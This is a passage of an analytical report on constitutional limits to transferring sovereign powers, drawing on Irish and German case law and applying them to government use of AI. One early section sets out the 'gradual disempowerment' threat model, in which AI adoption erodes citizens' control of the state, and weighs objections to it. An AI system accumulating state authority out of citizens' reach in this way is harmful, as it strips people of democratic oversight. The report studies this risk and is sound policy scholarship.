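# Constitutional limits on transferring sovereign powers, and whether they should govern transfers of public authority to AI

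## Sovereign powers and the question AI raises

Constitutional limits on the transfer of sovereign powers set how far a state may let an outside body make decisions that bind the state or its people, and who must agree first. Sovereign powers are the powers to make law, govern, judge and use force in binding ways. Much of the modern law on these limits grew out of European integration. In *Crotty v An Taoiseach* (1987), the Irish Supreme Court stopped the government from ratifying a European treaty without a referendum. In its Lisbon judgment (2009), the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the German constitution forbids transferring some powers at all. Governments have since begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) in their offices, courts and legislatures, and some researchers fear that control of the state could pass to AI systems without anyone having voted for it. The limits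 that courts developed for treaties may or may not be suited to addressing that risk.

### Who holds public power, and how hard it is to move

Lawyers usually sort public power into three kinds. The legislature makes the laws, the executive carries them out and runs the country from day to day, and the judiciary settles disputes about what the law requires. The usual reason for separating them, given in the British Institute of Human Rights' *Separation of Powers, Parliamentary Sovereignty & the Rule of Law*, is to stop any one branch from becoming too powerful.

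Many constitutions also name the source of this power. Under Article 6 of the Irish constitution, as published in the Constitute Project's *Ireland 1937 (rev. 2012)*, the powers of government "derive, under God, from the people", who have the right to choose their rulers and, "in final appeal", to decide questions of national policy. If officials hold power on the people's behalf, a government that transfers some of it is giving away something that belongs to the people, and there is at least a case for asking them.

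The procedure a state must follow depends on the kind of rule it wants to change. An ordinary law needs more votes for than against in the legislature, and the next legislature can repeal it the same way. Some constitutions add a middle category of "organic" laws, which the OECD says require special procedures, typically a higher quorum. A constitutional amendment changes the rules that ordinary laws have to obey, so it is normally harder to pass. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on constitution-writing, says this is to protect against "short-sighted or partisan amendments".

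Constitutions can make amendment harder by requiring a supermajority, a share of votes larger than half. ConstitutionNet's *Constitutional Provisions requiring the straight or indirect involvement of the people* lists several examples, including Germany, which requires two-thirds in both chambers of its parliament, and Brazil, which requires three-fifths in each chamber in two rounds of voting. Constitutions can also require a referendum, a vote of the whole electorate on a specific proposal. Article 46 of Ireland's constitution, reproduced in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for mandatory referendums at national level*, requires one for every amendment after both houses of parliament have passed it. A simple majority of the votes cast then decides the result (Dún Laoghaire-Rathdown County Council, 2023).

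An Irish amendment can pass a referendum by a single vote on a low turnout, while a German one can pass without a referendum, though rarely without some opposition support. It is not obvious which is stricter. The same rule can also be harder to meet in one country than in another. ConstitutionNet's *Requirements for Constitutional Amendments* observes that a two-thirds majority is very hard to reach in the United States but not especially hard in South Africa, and that the Swiss hold referendums routinely. A threshold borrowed for a new purpose is therefore unlikely to be as hard to meet as it was in its original setting.

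### What the European Union is in law

The European Union (EU) is a body of 27 states created by treaty. Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), it may act "only within the limits of the competences conferred upon it", and all other powers stay with the member states. Within those limits, it can make binding law. Under Article 288 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012), a regulation is directly binding in every member state, while a directive sets a result and lets national authorities choose how to achieve it. If EU law and national law conflict, national courts must follow EU law. The European Court of Justice established this primacy in its 1964 ruling *Costa v ENEL*. Mańko (2024) recounts the ruling's history in *Costa v Enel judgment*, written for the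 European Parliament's research service. The rule is still not in the text of the treaties, according to *Costa and the primacy of Union law*. Ministers from the member states vote on EU laws in the Council. According to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?*, sensitive matters such as foreign policy and enlargement need unanimity, which gives each state a veto, but about 80% of legislative work is decided by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

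In this report, a transfer of powers is an act that lets a body outside the state's own constitutional organs take decisions that bind the state or its people. The effect is easy to see under qualified majority voting, where a government can vote against a law, lose, and still have to apply it at home.

The treaties do not settle how a country should consent to this. Under Article 48 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, treaty amendments made by the ordinary procedure take effect only once every member state has ratified them "in accordance with their respective constitutional requirements". National referendums, supermajorities and court challenges all come in through that phrase. (The same article contains a bridging clause, by which the heads of government can, acting unanimously, move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority without a new treaty, unless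 a national parliament objects within six months. So even here, power can shift without a fresh signature.)

### Losing control of a state by small steps

A state could also hand decisions to software instead of a council of ministers. A ministry might let an AI system decide who receives a benefit or which tax returns to pursue, and later let it propose the rules as well. Has the state then transferred some of its powers, and if so, who should have had to agree? Whether this counts as a transfer in the legal sense is a difficult question, but there is a reason to ask that has little to do with legal categories. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of that reason.

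Their argument starts from why states serve their citizens. One reason is elections. A less visible reason, which they think may matter more, is that states need people to pay taxes, staff the offices and the army, and comply with the law without constant force. A government that mistreats too many people loses revenue or finds that its police will not carry out an order. The nearest thing to a test case is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources. Such states depend less on taxes from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to those citizens.

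AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produce much of a country's output, more tax revenue comes from their profits than from people's wages. Automated surveillance and weapons reduce the need for soldiers and police, who might refuse orders. AI that drafts and interprets legislation may make the law too complex for people to use without AI help. Officials have respectable reasons to take each of these steps, since AI systems work faster than clerks, cost less and don't take bribes, and rival states may have them too. All of this could happen without a malfunction or a plot. Kulveit and colleagues expect the outward forms of government to survive. Parliaments would still vote, but members would turn to AI for advice on what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law is, and the boards that oversee the AI systems would need more AI to do it.

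The incentives in this argument are clear, but its end state is a projection. The analogy with oil states is also limited, because people still run the ministries and the police there. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", although the history of technology is full of movements, backlashes and reversals. This objection has some merit. For example, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes a highly publicised failure in the Netherlands that helped bring down a government.

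Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection and answer that the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence policy and public opinion, which makes resistance harder to organise. This seems right, but it shows only that resistance could fail.

Jedlička's point may strengthen the case for a constitutional rule that forces the question into the open at some point. If people are likely to resist, somebody will use such a rule. Opponents need an occasion to object. A treaty provides one, with a text, a signature and a ratification that a citizen can challenge in court, but several hundred separate decisions to buy or extend software do not.

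*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost their practical influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on a system or temporarily handing it a task does not qualify. People constantly delegate while keeping the ability to change the instructions. According to the paper, the danger is that individually reasonable delegations can together weaken the institutions people would use to revise those delegations.

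### Why an obedient AI does not solve the problem

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which in its narrow sense means getting a system to do what its principal (the person or body it acts for) intends. Success at this would not remove the worry about states, because the citizen is usually not the principal.

A minister who does not want to answer for refused disability claims might instruct an AI system to decide all claims, adjust the criteria as budgets change, and handle the appeals. If the system does this honestly and without error, it is fully aligned in the narrow sense. But a claimant who wants a different policy now faces a process that no official follows in detail, and the minister can say with some truth that the system made the decision. The minister had the authority to give the instruction, but nobody asked the people who lost control as a result.

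Obedient AI can make it harder for people to control their government. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as how people keep a government's goals in line with their own, and notes that a government's control can grow at the people's expense. An administration of perfectly loyal machines is a clear way for that to happen. Human officials stall, leak, and sometimes refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues count this discretion among the things that tie a state to its population. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", because institutions can drift away from human interests even when every system in them follows its specification.

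AI could also give citizens more of a voice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI systems could speak for people who have no time to attend local government proceedings, and Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates among their proposals. Whether such systems give citizens more of a voice depends on whose instructions they follow and whether those people can change the instructions.

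The two works disagree about how much law can do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* expects law to be a key means of preserving commitments to human participation under pressure to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. They think the incentive to evade a rule grows with the usefulness of the AI it forbids, and that a country that abstains may fall behind one that doesn't. A constitutional threshold would face the same pressure, but the officials under that pressure could not repeal it by themselves, as they could an ordinary statute.

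### How far governments use AI now

The United States requires most federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. Brookings counted more than 3,600 entries from 41 agencies for 2025, up 69% on 2024 and about five times the 2023 figure of 710. Many concern back-office work, but 170 of the Justice Department's entries support law enforcement, and 17 of the Social Security Administration's, about half its list, help with services and benefits processing.

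These numbers omit much of the state's use of force because the Defense Department and certain intelligence agencies are exempt. Agencies report their own uses, and some listed ordinary statistical software as AI. Of the uses with a reported stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or not yet in service. The numbers also count uses rather than decisions, and one use might involve a dozen files or several million.

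For sovereign powers, we should distinguish between AI that helps with a decision and AI that makes it. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, a December 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, collects examples from all three branches of government. In 2023, Brazilian lawmakers passed what the essay calls the first law written entirely by AI. The US judge Kevin Newsom has consulted AI for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. In both cases AI only assisted, at least formally, because human lawmakers voted and a human judge ruled. Schneier and Sanders accordingly describe the public as governed "with" AI and not yet fully "by" it.

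But an official who signs whatever an AI system recommends has made the decision in law and perhaps not in fact. US rules are meant to catch such cases by classing a use as "high-impact" when the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a consequential outcome. Agencies put 445 uses in that class for 2025, about one in eight. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in service lacked some of the required information on how the agency was managing the risks. The previous administration's test was wider, covering systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the stricter category between 2024 and 2025, more than half of them on the ground that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Two agencies in the same department applied the current test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed uses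 from the high-impact class on that ground, while Customs and Border Protection kept in uses whose output was not the "sole basis" for action. If a government cannot consistently identify which of its systems make decisions, it would struggle to identify when it had transferred a power to one.

Contractors had a part in 72% of the AI systems in service whose origins agencies disclosed, so an outside body is often involved. But unlike the Council of the European Union, a software supplier has no vote, and the agency can, on paper, cancel its contract. Constitutional limits on transfer developed around treaties, which have a date and a text and must be ratified, whereas AI tends to enter government through pilot projects that are never ended. Yet the reason for consulting the people, that the power is theirs, does not obviously depend on what receives it. Should rules made for treaties also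 govern transfers of public authority to AI?

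## The Irish test for when a transfer needs a referendum

In Ireland, any change to the constitution needs a referendum, but no separate rule requires one for a transfer of powers. A line of Supreme Court judgments establishes which treaties the government cannot ratify under the constitution as it stands. If the government wants to ratify such a treaty, it must first ask the people to change the constitution. The Irish test therefore concerns what the government and parliament may do on their own authority, and a referendum can permit a transfer that exceeds it.

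The leading case is the Supreme Court of Ireland's *Crotty v. An Taoiseach* (1987), which concerned the Single European Act, a treaty that the twelve members of the European Economic Community agreed in 1986. The Act amended the treaties of the European Communities, the forerunners of the EU, and its Title III turned the members' informal cooperation on foreign policy into treaty obligations. The Irish government planned to ratify all of it without a referendum, but Raymond Crotty, a private citizen, obtained an injunction on Christmas Eve 1986, as Cahill recounts in *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland* (2023). The Supreme Court gave judgment the following April. It applied one test to the Community amendments, which passed, and another to Title III, which failed.

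### What the voters approved in 1972

Ireland joined the European Communities in 1973, after a referendum the year before had added a clause to Article 29 of the constitution. The clause's first sentence allowed the State to join three Communities, each identified by its founding treaty. The second protected from constitutional challenge any act "necessitated by the obligations of membership". The second sentence did not help the government in *Crotty*, because membership did not oblige a state to agree to a new treaty, so the case depended on how much the first sentence's permission to join covered.

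Crotty argued that the people had approved the treaties as they stood, so any later amendment needed a fresh vote. The government argued that they had approved membership of Communities that were always going to develop. The judges thought the first view too narrow and the second too broad, and held that the people's approval covered amendments that "do not alter the essential scope or objectives of the Communities".

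The Single European Act moved six kinds of Council decision from unanimity to qualified majority. The court acknowledged that this was significant. It defined sovereignty in this context as "the unfettered right to decide: to say yes or no", and it called unanimity "a valuable shield". But majority voting also helps a state that wants a proposal to pass. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the Economic Community, had also provided for many subjects to move from unanimity to majority voting after a set period, so voters in 1972 had joined an organisation whose voting rules already changed in this way. Similarly, the judges found that a new court beneath the European Court of Justice did not materially extend the judicial power Ireland had already ceded, and that new treaty articles on research, the environment and social policy fell within the original aims. They concluded that none of these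 changes needed a referendum.

The judges warned that their ruling did not mean every other subject still requiring unanimity could be moved to majority voting without a referendum. The absence of a published dissent does not show that the judges all agreed, because the constitution at that time allowed the court to publish only one opinion on the validity of an Act.

This test relies partly on a fiction, because the court has to identify the scope and objectives that the people "must be deemed to have" had in mind, and in practice it takes them from the treaties. That is workable, since the Treaty of Rome listed its aims, but one of those aims was "closer relations between the States belonging to it", which a willing court could interpret to cover a great deal.

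### Why the foreign policy title failed

Title III did not amend the Community treaties, so the 1972 permission did not cover it. The government relied instead on its ordinary constitutional power to conduct foreign relations. The Dáil, the lower house of parliament, had approved the terms, and the government planned to ratify by depositing a document, without an Act of parliament.

The members made fairly soft commitments to one another. They agreed to "endeavour" to formulate and implement a European foreign policy, to consult before settling their final positions, to take "full account" of their partners' views, and to avoid impeding a consensus as far as possible. Three of the five judges (Walsh, Henchy and Hederman) held that Ireland could not ratify these commitments without amending its constitution.

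Walsh began with Article 6, under which the powers of government derive from the people and only the organs established by the constitution may exercise them or authorise their exercise. The government and the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament) are therefore "both creatures of the Constitution", and neither can transfer its powers to another body unless the constitution expressly allows it. The people had given the government full freedom to decide foreign policy as each occasion required. In Walsh's view, the government had no power to give up that freedom. A binding promise about how to reach decisions would give up part of it, because the right to say yes or no would be "materially qualified". By approving membership in 1972, the voters had accepted limits on Ireland's freedom to legislate and to make economic policy. Walsh considered foreign policy just as much a mark of sovereignty, so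 limits on it also needed the voters' agreement.

Henchy focused more on the treaty's purpose. Under the Irish constitution, the standard for foreign policy is the common good of the Irish people. Title III would have made the members' common positions a "point of reference" for national policy, with no exception for positions that conflicted with Ireland's constitution. Counsel for the government said that the changes were slight and did little more than formalise existing practice. Henchy thought counsel overlooked the difference between a practice and a treaty, as well as where this treaty was meant to lead. It was "not designed in static terms", and ratification would commit Ireland to a programme that "would trench progressively on Ireland's independence and sovereignty" in foreign relations. However, he saw no constitutional bar to a non-binding arrangement to consult other states.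 Hederman agreed with both colleagues and described the organs of the State as guardians of their powers, "not the disposers of them".

Chief Justice Finlay, dissenting, read Title III as imposing "an obligation to listen and consult" and giving Ireland a right to be heard in return. In his reading, it gave no other state a right to override or veto an Irish decision and did not require Ireland to cede any national interest. He reasoned that a modern state that wants cooperation on foreign policy has to offer more than vague promises, and he found nothing in the constitution that required a referendum on each such arrangement. Griffin agreed, and pointed out that the member states had consulted one another in this way since 1970, before Ireland joined.

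The dissenters also doubted that the court should be deciding the matter. The constitution makes the government answerable to the Dáil for its treaties. On their reading, the courts may step in when the government threatens an individual's constitutional rights or shows "clear disregard" for its constitutional duties. The "clear disregard" standard came from an earlier case about an Anglo-Irish communiqué on Northern Ireland. Both dissenters accepted that a European political union would need a constitutional amendment, but they did not think a promise to talk amounted to such a union.

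Walsh explained why a court may need to act before Ireland ratifies a treaty. Other states need not check whether Ireland has followed its own constitution. Once Ireland ratifies the treaty, it is bound by it under international law, even if an Irish court later finds the treaty unconstitutional. A court that waited for a concrete injury could therefore act too late to prevent the commitment.

### Why duties to consult failed when majority voting passed

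The two rulings look the wrong way round if sovereignty is the right to say yes or no, because only Title III needed a referendum. Majority voting removed that right for six kinds of decision and can bind Ireland to a law it voted against. Title III left the right formally intact, and even Henchy accepted that the members could not reach a common position without Ireland's consent.

This is because the court asked whether the government had authority for each loss, rather than weighing one loss against the other. The law of agency works in much the same way. An agent with no authority over a house may not even rent out its garage, though an agent authorised to sell the house may sell all of it. The people had authorised a Community that could outvote Ireland on economic matters, but they had not authorised anything on foreign policy, so even a small commitment there exceeded the government's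 authority.

That removes the contradiction, but it leaves a difficulty in the second test. Every treaty limits the freedom of the government that signs it. Walsh said that the government could not agree with other states "to exercise that power in a particular way". Read literally, those words would rule out much ordinary diplomacy, although Walsh plainly accepted that governments make treaties. Henchy's reasons are easier to limit, because they apply to an agreement whose demands will grow and whose subject matter has no obvious limit. I think Finlay had the stronger argument about what Title III required on the day of ratification, but Henchy was asking what it would require later.

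### How *Pringle* narrowed the second test

The European Stability Mechanism is a fund through which euro-area states lend to members in financial trouble. The Irish government took the treaty that created it through parliament without a referendum, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held by six to one in *Pringle v Government of Ireland* that this was constitutional. According to Cahill, the majority did not overrule *Crotty* but read it as a case specifically about external relations and giving up powers of government. The dissenting judge thought there should have been a referendum and warned against "emptying that great case of meaning".

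Irish Legal News' *High Court: Constitutional challenge to CETA by Green Party TD rejected* reports that the court later contrasted the treaty in *Crotty* with technical trade agreements. The *Crotty* treaty required states to coordinate future foreign policy on an unlimited range of issues. A technical trade agreement sets out its policies and scope in advance, so a government that signs one makes a decision without giving away its power to make decisions.

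Some narrowing of this kind was unavoidable because Walsh's words would apply so broadly. But clear scope is an imperfect measure of how much a state gives up. Ireland gives up more under a perfectly clear rule that other states may outvote it on a listed subject than under a vague duty to consult. Clear scope does ensure that the Dáil can know what it is approving.

### *Costello* and the power to refuse an award

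The next case, *Costello v The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General*, concerned judicial power. The dispute was over the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA), a treaty between Canada, the EU and the EU's member states. Most of CETA has applied provisionally since September 2017, but the case concerned Chapter 8, under which foreign investors could bring claims against Ireland before special tribunals. Hogan (2022), one of several judgments in the case, shows how large such claims can be with an example under a different treaty. After Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, a Swedish state-owned company sought about €4.7 billion from it and settled for €1.4 billion.

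The government planned to get the Dáil's approval and then ratify. Patrick Costello, a Green Party member of the Dáil whose party was in government, went to court to stop it. According to the Oireachtas' *Bill Digest of the Arbitration (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025), Costello argued that ratification would violate Ireland's sovereignty over its laws and courts, and that only a constitutional amendment could permit it. The High Court disagreed in the ruling that relied on *Pringle*, and the appeal went directly to the Supreme Court.

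The seven judges who heard the case agreed that EU membership did not oblige Ireland to ratify CETA, so the constitutional protection for acts necessitated by membership did not apply. RTÉ's *Costello wins court challenge over CETA ratification* reports that on the main question they ruled, by four to three, that the constitution precluded ratification as Irish law then stood.

Hogan explains that the case was hard because the CETA tribunals fall between two clearer examples. Ordinary commercial arbitration raises no constitutional problem, while joining a permanent international court whose rulings bind in national law would "quite obviously" need an amendment. Article 34 of the constitution requires justice to be administered by judges in courts established by law, but under CETA an outside body would decide whether the State was liable for how it applied its own public law.

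Hogan, who agreed with Dunne's lead judgment on this point, objected chiefly that a tribunal's award would become enforceable through the Irish High Court almost automatically. The court could not refuse, even if the award compromised fundamental constitutional values or conflicted with EU law. Charleton described how a Canadian investor could lose in the Irish courts, all the way up to the Supreme Court, then complain of unfairness to the tribunal and obtain a ruling that Ireland had to enforce against itself.

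Hogan would have gone further and held that CETA also compromised the Oireachtas's freedom to legislate, because the State could owe damages for a law it had passed in good faith. He also objected that a joint committee could issue interpretations that bound the tribunals, which he regarded as amending the treaty in practice without the Dáil's consent. That objection resembles Henchy's worry about a treaty that grows after ratification.

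Hogan shared other judges' unease about ruling on tribunals that had not yet decided anything. But if all the member states ratified CETA and it came into force, it would become an obligation of EU membership, and Irish courts could no longer test it against the constitution. Walsh had made a similar point about international law in 1987. In both cases, a challenge would be useful only before anyone could show what harm the treaty would do.

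In a second vote in *Costello*, the judges held by six to one that Ireland could ratify without a referendum if the Oireachtas first amended the Arbitration Act 2010. In Hogan's version of the amendment, the High Court would need an express power to refuse to enforce an award that materially compromised the State's constitutional identity, the fundamental principles of its constitutional order, or its duty to give effect to EU law.

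So an ordinary law, passed by a simple majority, could let Ireland ratify a treaty that would otherwise need a referendum. This makes sense if the objection is to losing the final say. Ireland may let an outside body decide claims against it, provided that an Irish court can refuse to enforce a decision that undermines the constitution. It is harder to reconcile with Dunne's own summary of the earlier cases, which Cahill quotes. That summary says a referendum is necessary where a treaty "restrains or diminishes the exercise by the organs of the State" of their constitutional powers. CETA would still restrain the exercise of those powers after the amendment, though to a lesser degree.

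The seventh judge did not accept that the proposed amendment would solve the problem. In a passage quoted by The Independent, the judge called it "a contradiction of Ceta" and said that it would need a protocol to the treaty, which did not seem possible. This objection has force, because if CETA obliges Ireland to honour awards, a domestic statute cannot cancel that obligation towards Canada. Under the amendment, the High Court could protect the Irish legal order by refusing to enforce an unacceptable award, but Ireland might then be in breach of the treaty and have to pay for the refusal.

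### What Ireland has done about CETA since

The government took the route the six judges had left open. The Law Society of Ireland's *CETA ratification challenge accepted by Supreme Court* reports that the government first responded that ratification could follow changes to domestic law and did not need a referendum. The legislation took until June 2026.

The Oireachtas' *Arbitration (Amendment) Act 2026* inserts a new section 25A into the 2010 Act. An investor with a CETA award must ask the High Court for leave to enforce it, and the court's decision can be appealed only to the Supreme Court. An award cannot be enforced if doing so would compromise "the constitutional order of the State" or the autonomy of the EU's legal order. These grounds follow Hogan's closely, but the Act does not define "constitutional order", so judges will have to decide what it covers when an award comes before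 them.

The section also covers an agreement between the EU and Chile and allows the foreign minister to add other investment agreements by order. Either house can annul an order within 21 sitting days. The Government of Ireland's *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill signed into law* (2026) lists Mexico, Singapore and Vietnam as further partners whose agreements contain similar provisions. An order does not itself ratify a treaty, but it can extend the safeguard to another agreement with much less procedure than the Supreme Court case and Act of parliament that it took to create it.

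On the day of signature, Helen McEntee, the foreign minister, announced plans to ratify CETA. Two days later Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin member of the European Parliament, and her assistant Sárán Fogarty applied to the High Court to prevent ratification. According to the Waterford News & Star's *Agreement reached on hearing over EU-Canada trade dispute* (2026), the government's counsel said the government did not intend to ratify without giving one day's notice. The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing Sinn Féin MEP's challenge to EU-Canada free trade deal* (2026) reports that the hearing opened on 27 October. No judgment had appeared by early December.

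Even if Ireland ratifies, the tribunals will not start work at once. Torys' *CETA investment regime picks up steam* (2026) notes that all 27 EU states must ratify the investment disputes regime.

### Objections to the doctrine

One complaint about the Irish case law is that nobody can predict it. The Supreme Court split three to two on Title III in *Crotty* and four to three on ratification in *Costello*, so one changed vote would have reversed either result. A government that cannot tell whether a treaty requires a referendum has a reason to hold one to be safe, and a treaty that every member state must ratify then cannot take effect until Ireland votes. Cahill, who defends *Crotty*, acknowledges the turmoil this caused when Irish voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, before approving each in a second referendum.

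The dissent in *Crotty* supports the more basic objection that the court took a political judgment away from the body meant to make it. The Dáil can question ministers about a treaty, refuse to approve it in many cases, and remove the government. Five judges may not be better placed than the Dáil to decide whether a duty to consult threatens Irish independence.

The doctrine is also easy to avoid. Since Henchy allowed non-binding consultation, a government could follow its partners' foreign policy on every issue for twenty years without a referendum, so long as it never promised to. The members had already cooperated informally for sixteen years before they wrote Title III. Because the test depends on legal obligation, even a weak promise can require a referendum, while a strong habit of following partners does not. Legal obligation may therefore be a poor guide to who is making the decisions.

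Cahill's defence rests on popular sovereignty, the principle from which Walsh began. Ireland's long struggle for independence helps to explain why that principle is so important in its constitution. Cahill also counts 41 proposed constitutional changes put to the Irish people since 1937, so a referendum is less of an upheaval there than it would be in many countries.

A practical argument also answers part of the complaint about habits. A new government can abandon a habit on its first day in office but not a treaty obligation, so voters who elect it to change a policy fixed by treaty may find that it can't. It is therefore reasonable for the court to look for binding force, because that determines how much the next election can change. This argument supports the distinction between a practice and a treaty, but it does not show that the judges drew the line in the right place in 1987. It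 also assumes that governments can drop their habits, which is less certain when a state has come to depend on them.

### The test in order

No Irish court has set the test out as a checklist. Arranged in the order in which a government's lawyer might take them, the questions from the three cases are these:

1. Is the State making a binding commitment? The courts do not review a statement of policy, and a non-binding arrangement to consult needs no referendum.
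2. Does EU membership already oblige Ireland to do it? If so, the constitution cannot invalidate it. Neither the Single European Act nor CETA met this condition.
3. Have the people already approved it? An amendment to treaties they have accepted needs no new vote unless it alters the essential scope or objectives of what they joined.
4. If they have not, does the commitment give up a power to decide, or only use one? A treaty with defined policies and limits is likely to pass after *Pringle*. An open-ended duty to shape future decisions with other states failed in *Crotty*.
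5. If an outside body will make binding rulings, can an Irish court refuse to enforce one that compromises the constitution? Where the only defect is that it cannot, *Costello* allows the Oireachtas to supply the power by ordinary law.
6. If the defect remains, the government must win a referendum before it ratifies. Any citizen acting in good faith can ask the courts to hold it to this, without having to show a personal injury.

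## What the German constitution forbids transferring

In Ireland, a referendum can permit a transfer that the government could not make on its own. Under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, parliament can approve most transfers without a popular vote. But the Basic Law also contains principles that no majority in parliament may give up, and the Federal Constitutional Court has used them to work out what Germany cannot transfer to the European Union.

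### How the articles fit together

The procedure depends on what parliament wants to transfer and to whom. Under Article 24(1) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, the federation may transfer sovereign powers to international organisations "by a law". For transfers to the EU, the second sentence of Article 23(1) also requires the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of the Länder (the federal states). Under the third sentence, founding the EU, changing its treaties and adopting comparable rules that amend or supplement the Basic Law must also meet the requirements for constitutional amendments in Article 79(2) and (3).

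Article 79(2) requires two-thirds majorities in the Bundesrat and in the Bundestag, the elected chamber. It makes sense to apply this to EU treaties, because a treaty can change who makes the law in Germany without altering a word of the Basic Law. Schönberger, in *Lisbon in Karlsruhe*, takes the rule to cover European treaty revisions in general. (The question of when an ordinary law is enough decided the court's 2020 ruling on a European patent court.)

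Article 79(3), the eternity clause, rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into Länder, their part in making laws, or "the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20". Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable. Article 20 makes Germany "a democratic and social federal state", derives all state authority from the people, and binds the legislature to the constitution and the executive and judiciary to the law. Article 23(1) makes EU treaties subject to the eternity clause, so parliament cannot use them to make changes that the clause forbids.

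Article 146 envisages that the German people may one day replace the Basic Law with a new constitution. In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), usually called the Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court read this article as confirming a right older than the constitution. Lawyers call it constituent power, the power to found a constitutional order. Parliament, the government and the courts are constituted powers, which exist only because a constitution created them. Walsh relied on much the same distinction in *Crotty* when he called the Irish government and parliament creatures of the constitution. Unlike Irish voters, who vote on every constitutional amendment, German voters vote on none, so for them adopting a new constitution is a separate process from amending the existing one.

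### Why the framers did not rely on a supermajority

In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act won the two-thirds majority that the Weimar constitution of 1919 required for an amendment, so the dictatorship could claim a legal basis. But the government had already arrested many Communist deputies, and stormtroopers were in the building during the vote. Schönberger describes the eternity clause as the framers' response to this "pseudo-legal" slide into dictatorship. Halberstam and Möllers write in *The German Constitutional Court says “Ja zu Deutschland!”* that the drafters of the Basic Law wanted the clause as a sign of what the new constitution stood for, and that none of them believed a clause could save a political order.

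The Enabling Act was itself a transfer of powers, though to a cabinet rather than an outside body. A three-quarters threshold would have been a poor defence against it, because a government that can lock up its opponents can probably meet any threshold. The eternity clause instead limits what a vote can decide. The drawback is that today's voters cannot change certain choices of 1949 through parliament, however many of them want to. Even so, parliament has amended the Basic Law more than 60 times, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Constitution of the Federal Republic of Germany*, and Schönberger noted after the Lisbon judgment that the court had never struck down an amendment.

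The judges in the Lisbon case described the clause as a reaction to the "creeping erosion or sudden breakdown" of liberal democracy. The Enabling Act was a sudden breakdown, but the judges were more concerned with erosion when they applied the clause to Europe.

### How the right to vote came to limit treaties

The Treaty of Lisbon, signed in 2007, widened the EU's powers and allowed some treaty rules to change without a new treaty. Several citizens, 53 members of the Bundestag and the parliamentary group of the left-wing party Die Linke challenged the German law that approved the treaty.

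A citizen who brings a constitutional complaint in Germany must claim that their own rights have been violated. The complainants relied on Article 38, which guarantees the right to elect the Bundestag. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that this right protects more than the act of voting, because elections "would lose their meaning" if the elected body had too few tasks and powers. A transfer that left the Bundestag in that position would therefore violate every voter's rights, even if elections stayed free and fair. Like Walsh in *Crotty*, the judges acted before ratification, while a challenge could still prevent the commitment.

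Democracy is one of the Article 20 principles that the eternity clause protects, so this reading of the right to vote brought that clause into the case. An individual voter could now ask judges to test a treaty against limits that parliament could not change.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), a press release, reports that the judges were unanimous on the result and split seven to one on the reasoning. They upheld the treaty but found that a companion law gave the two chambers too little say in EU matters, and they barred ratification until parliament corrected it. Much of the judgment concerns treaties that nobody had yet proposed.

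### Limited and revocable transfers

The Federal Constitutional Court distinguished sovereignty from sovereign powers. Germany can transfer many powers to the EU and remain sovereign, as long as the member states stay "masters of the Treaties" and the EU's authority derives from theirs. The court explains what this requires in paragraph 233 of its judgment.

Germany may not give the EU Kompetenz-Kompetenz, the power to decide the extent of its own powers. If it did, limiting the EU to the powers conferred on it would mean little, because the EU would decide where those limits lay, and Germany would have consented to a transfer of unknown size. The judges ruled out "blanket authorisations" for similar reasons.

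Germany's Federal Constitutional Court wrote that a treaty can only outline a programme, and that Germany has to accept, up to a point, that institutions tend to interpret their own powers broadly. The court saw a danger in letting institutions create or expand powers without even a very limited outside check. If a treaty lets powers grow without a new ratification, the German parliament has to control that growth, a duty the court called "integration responsibility".

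Paragraph 233 also requires that each step be "limited in scope by the act transferring such powers" and "in principle be revocable". The EU treaties have no end date, but neither the other member states nor the EU may prevent Germany from leaving. The revocability test concerns the legal right to leave, so a transfer can pass it even if leaving would be very damaging.

The Treaty of Lisbon made the test easier to meet, because its Article 50 spelled out a right to withdraw. The court treated this as an existing right that the treaty only made visible. Bieber (2009), in *‘An Association of Sovereign States’*, argues that the right was new, which would mean that, on the court's own theory, the EU had been a state until Lisbon. Halberstam and Möllers, who criticise most of the judgment, accept that the right already existed. The dispute has mattered less since the treaty took effect, and the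 United Kingdom left under Article 50 in 2020.

### What parliament has to keep

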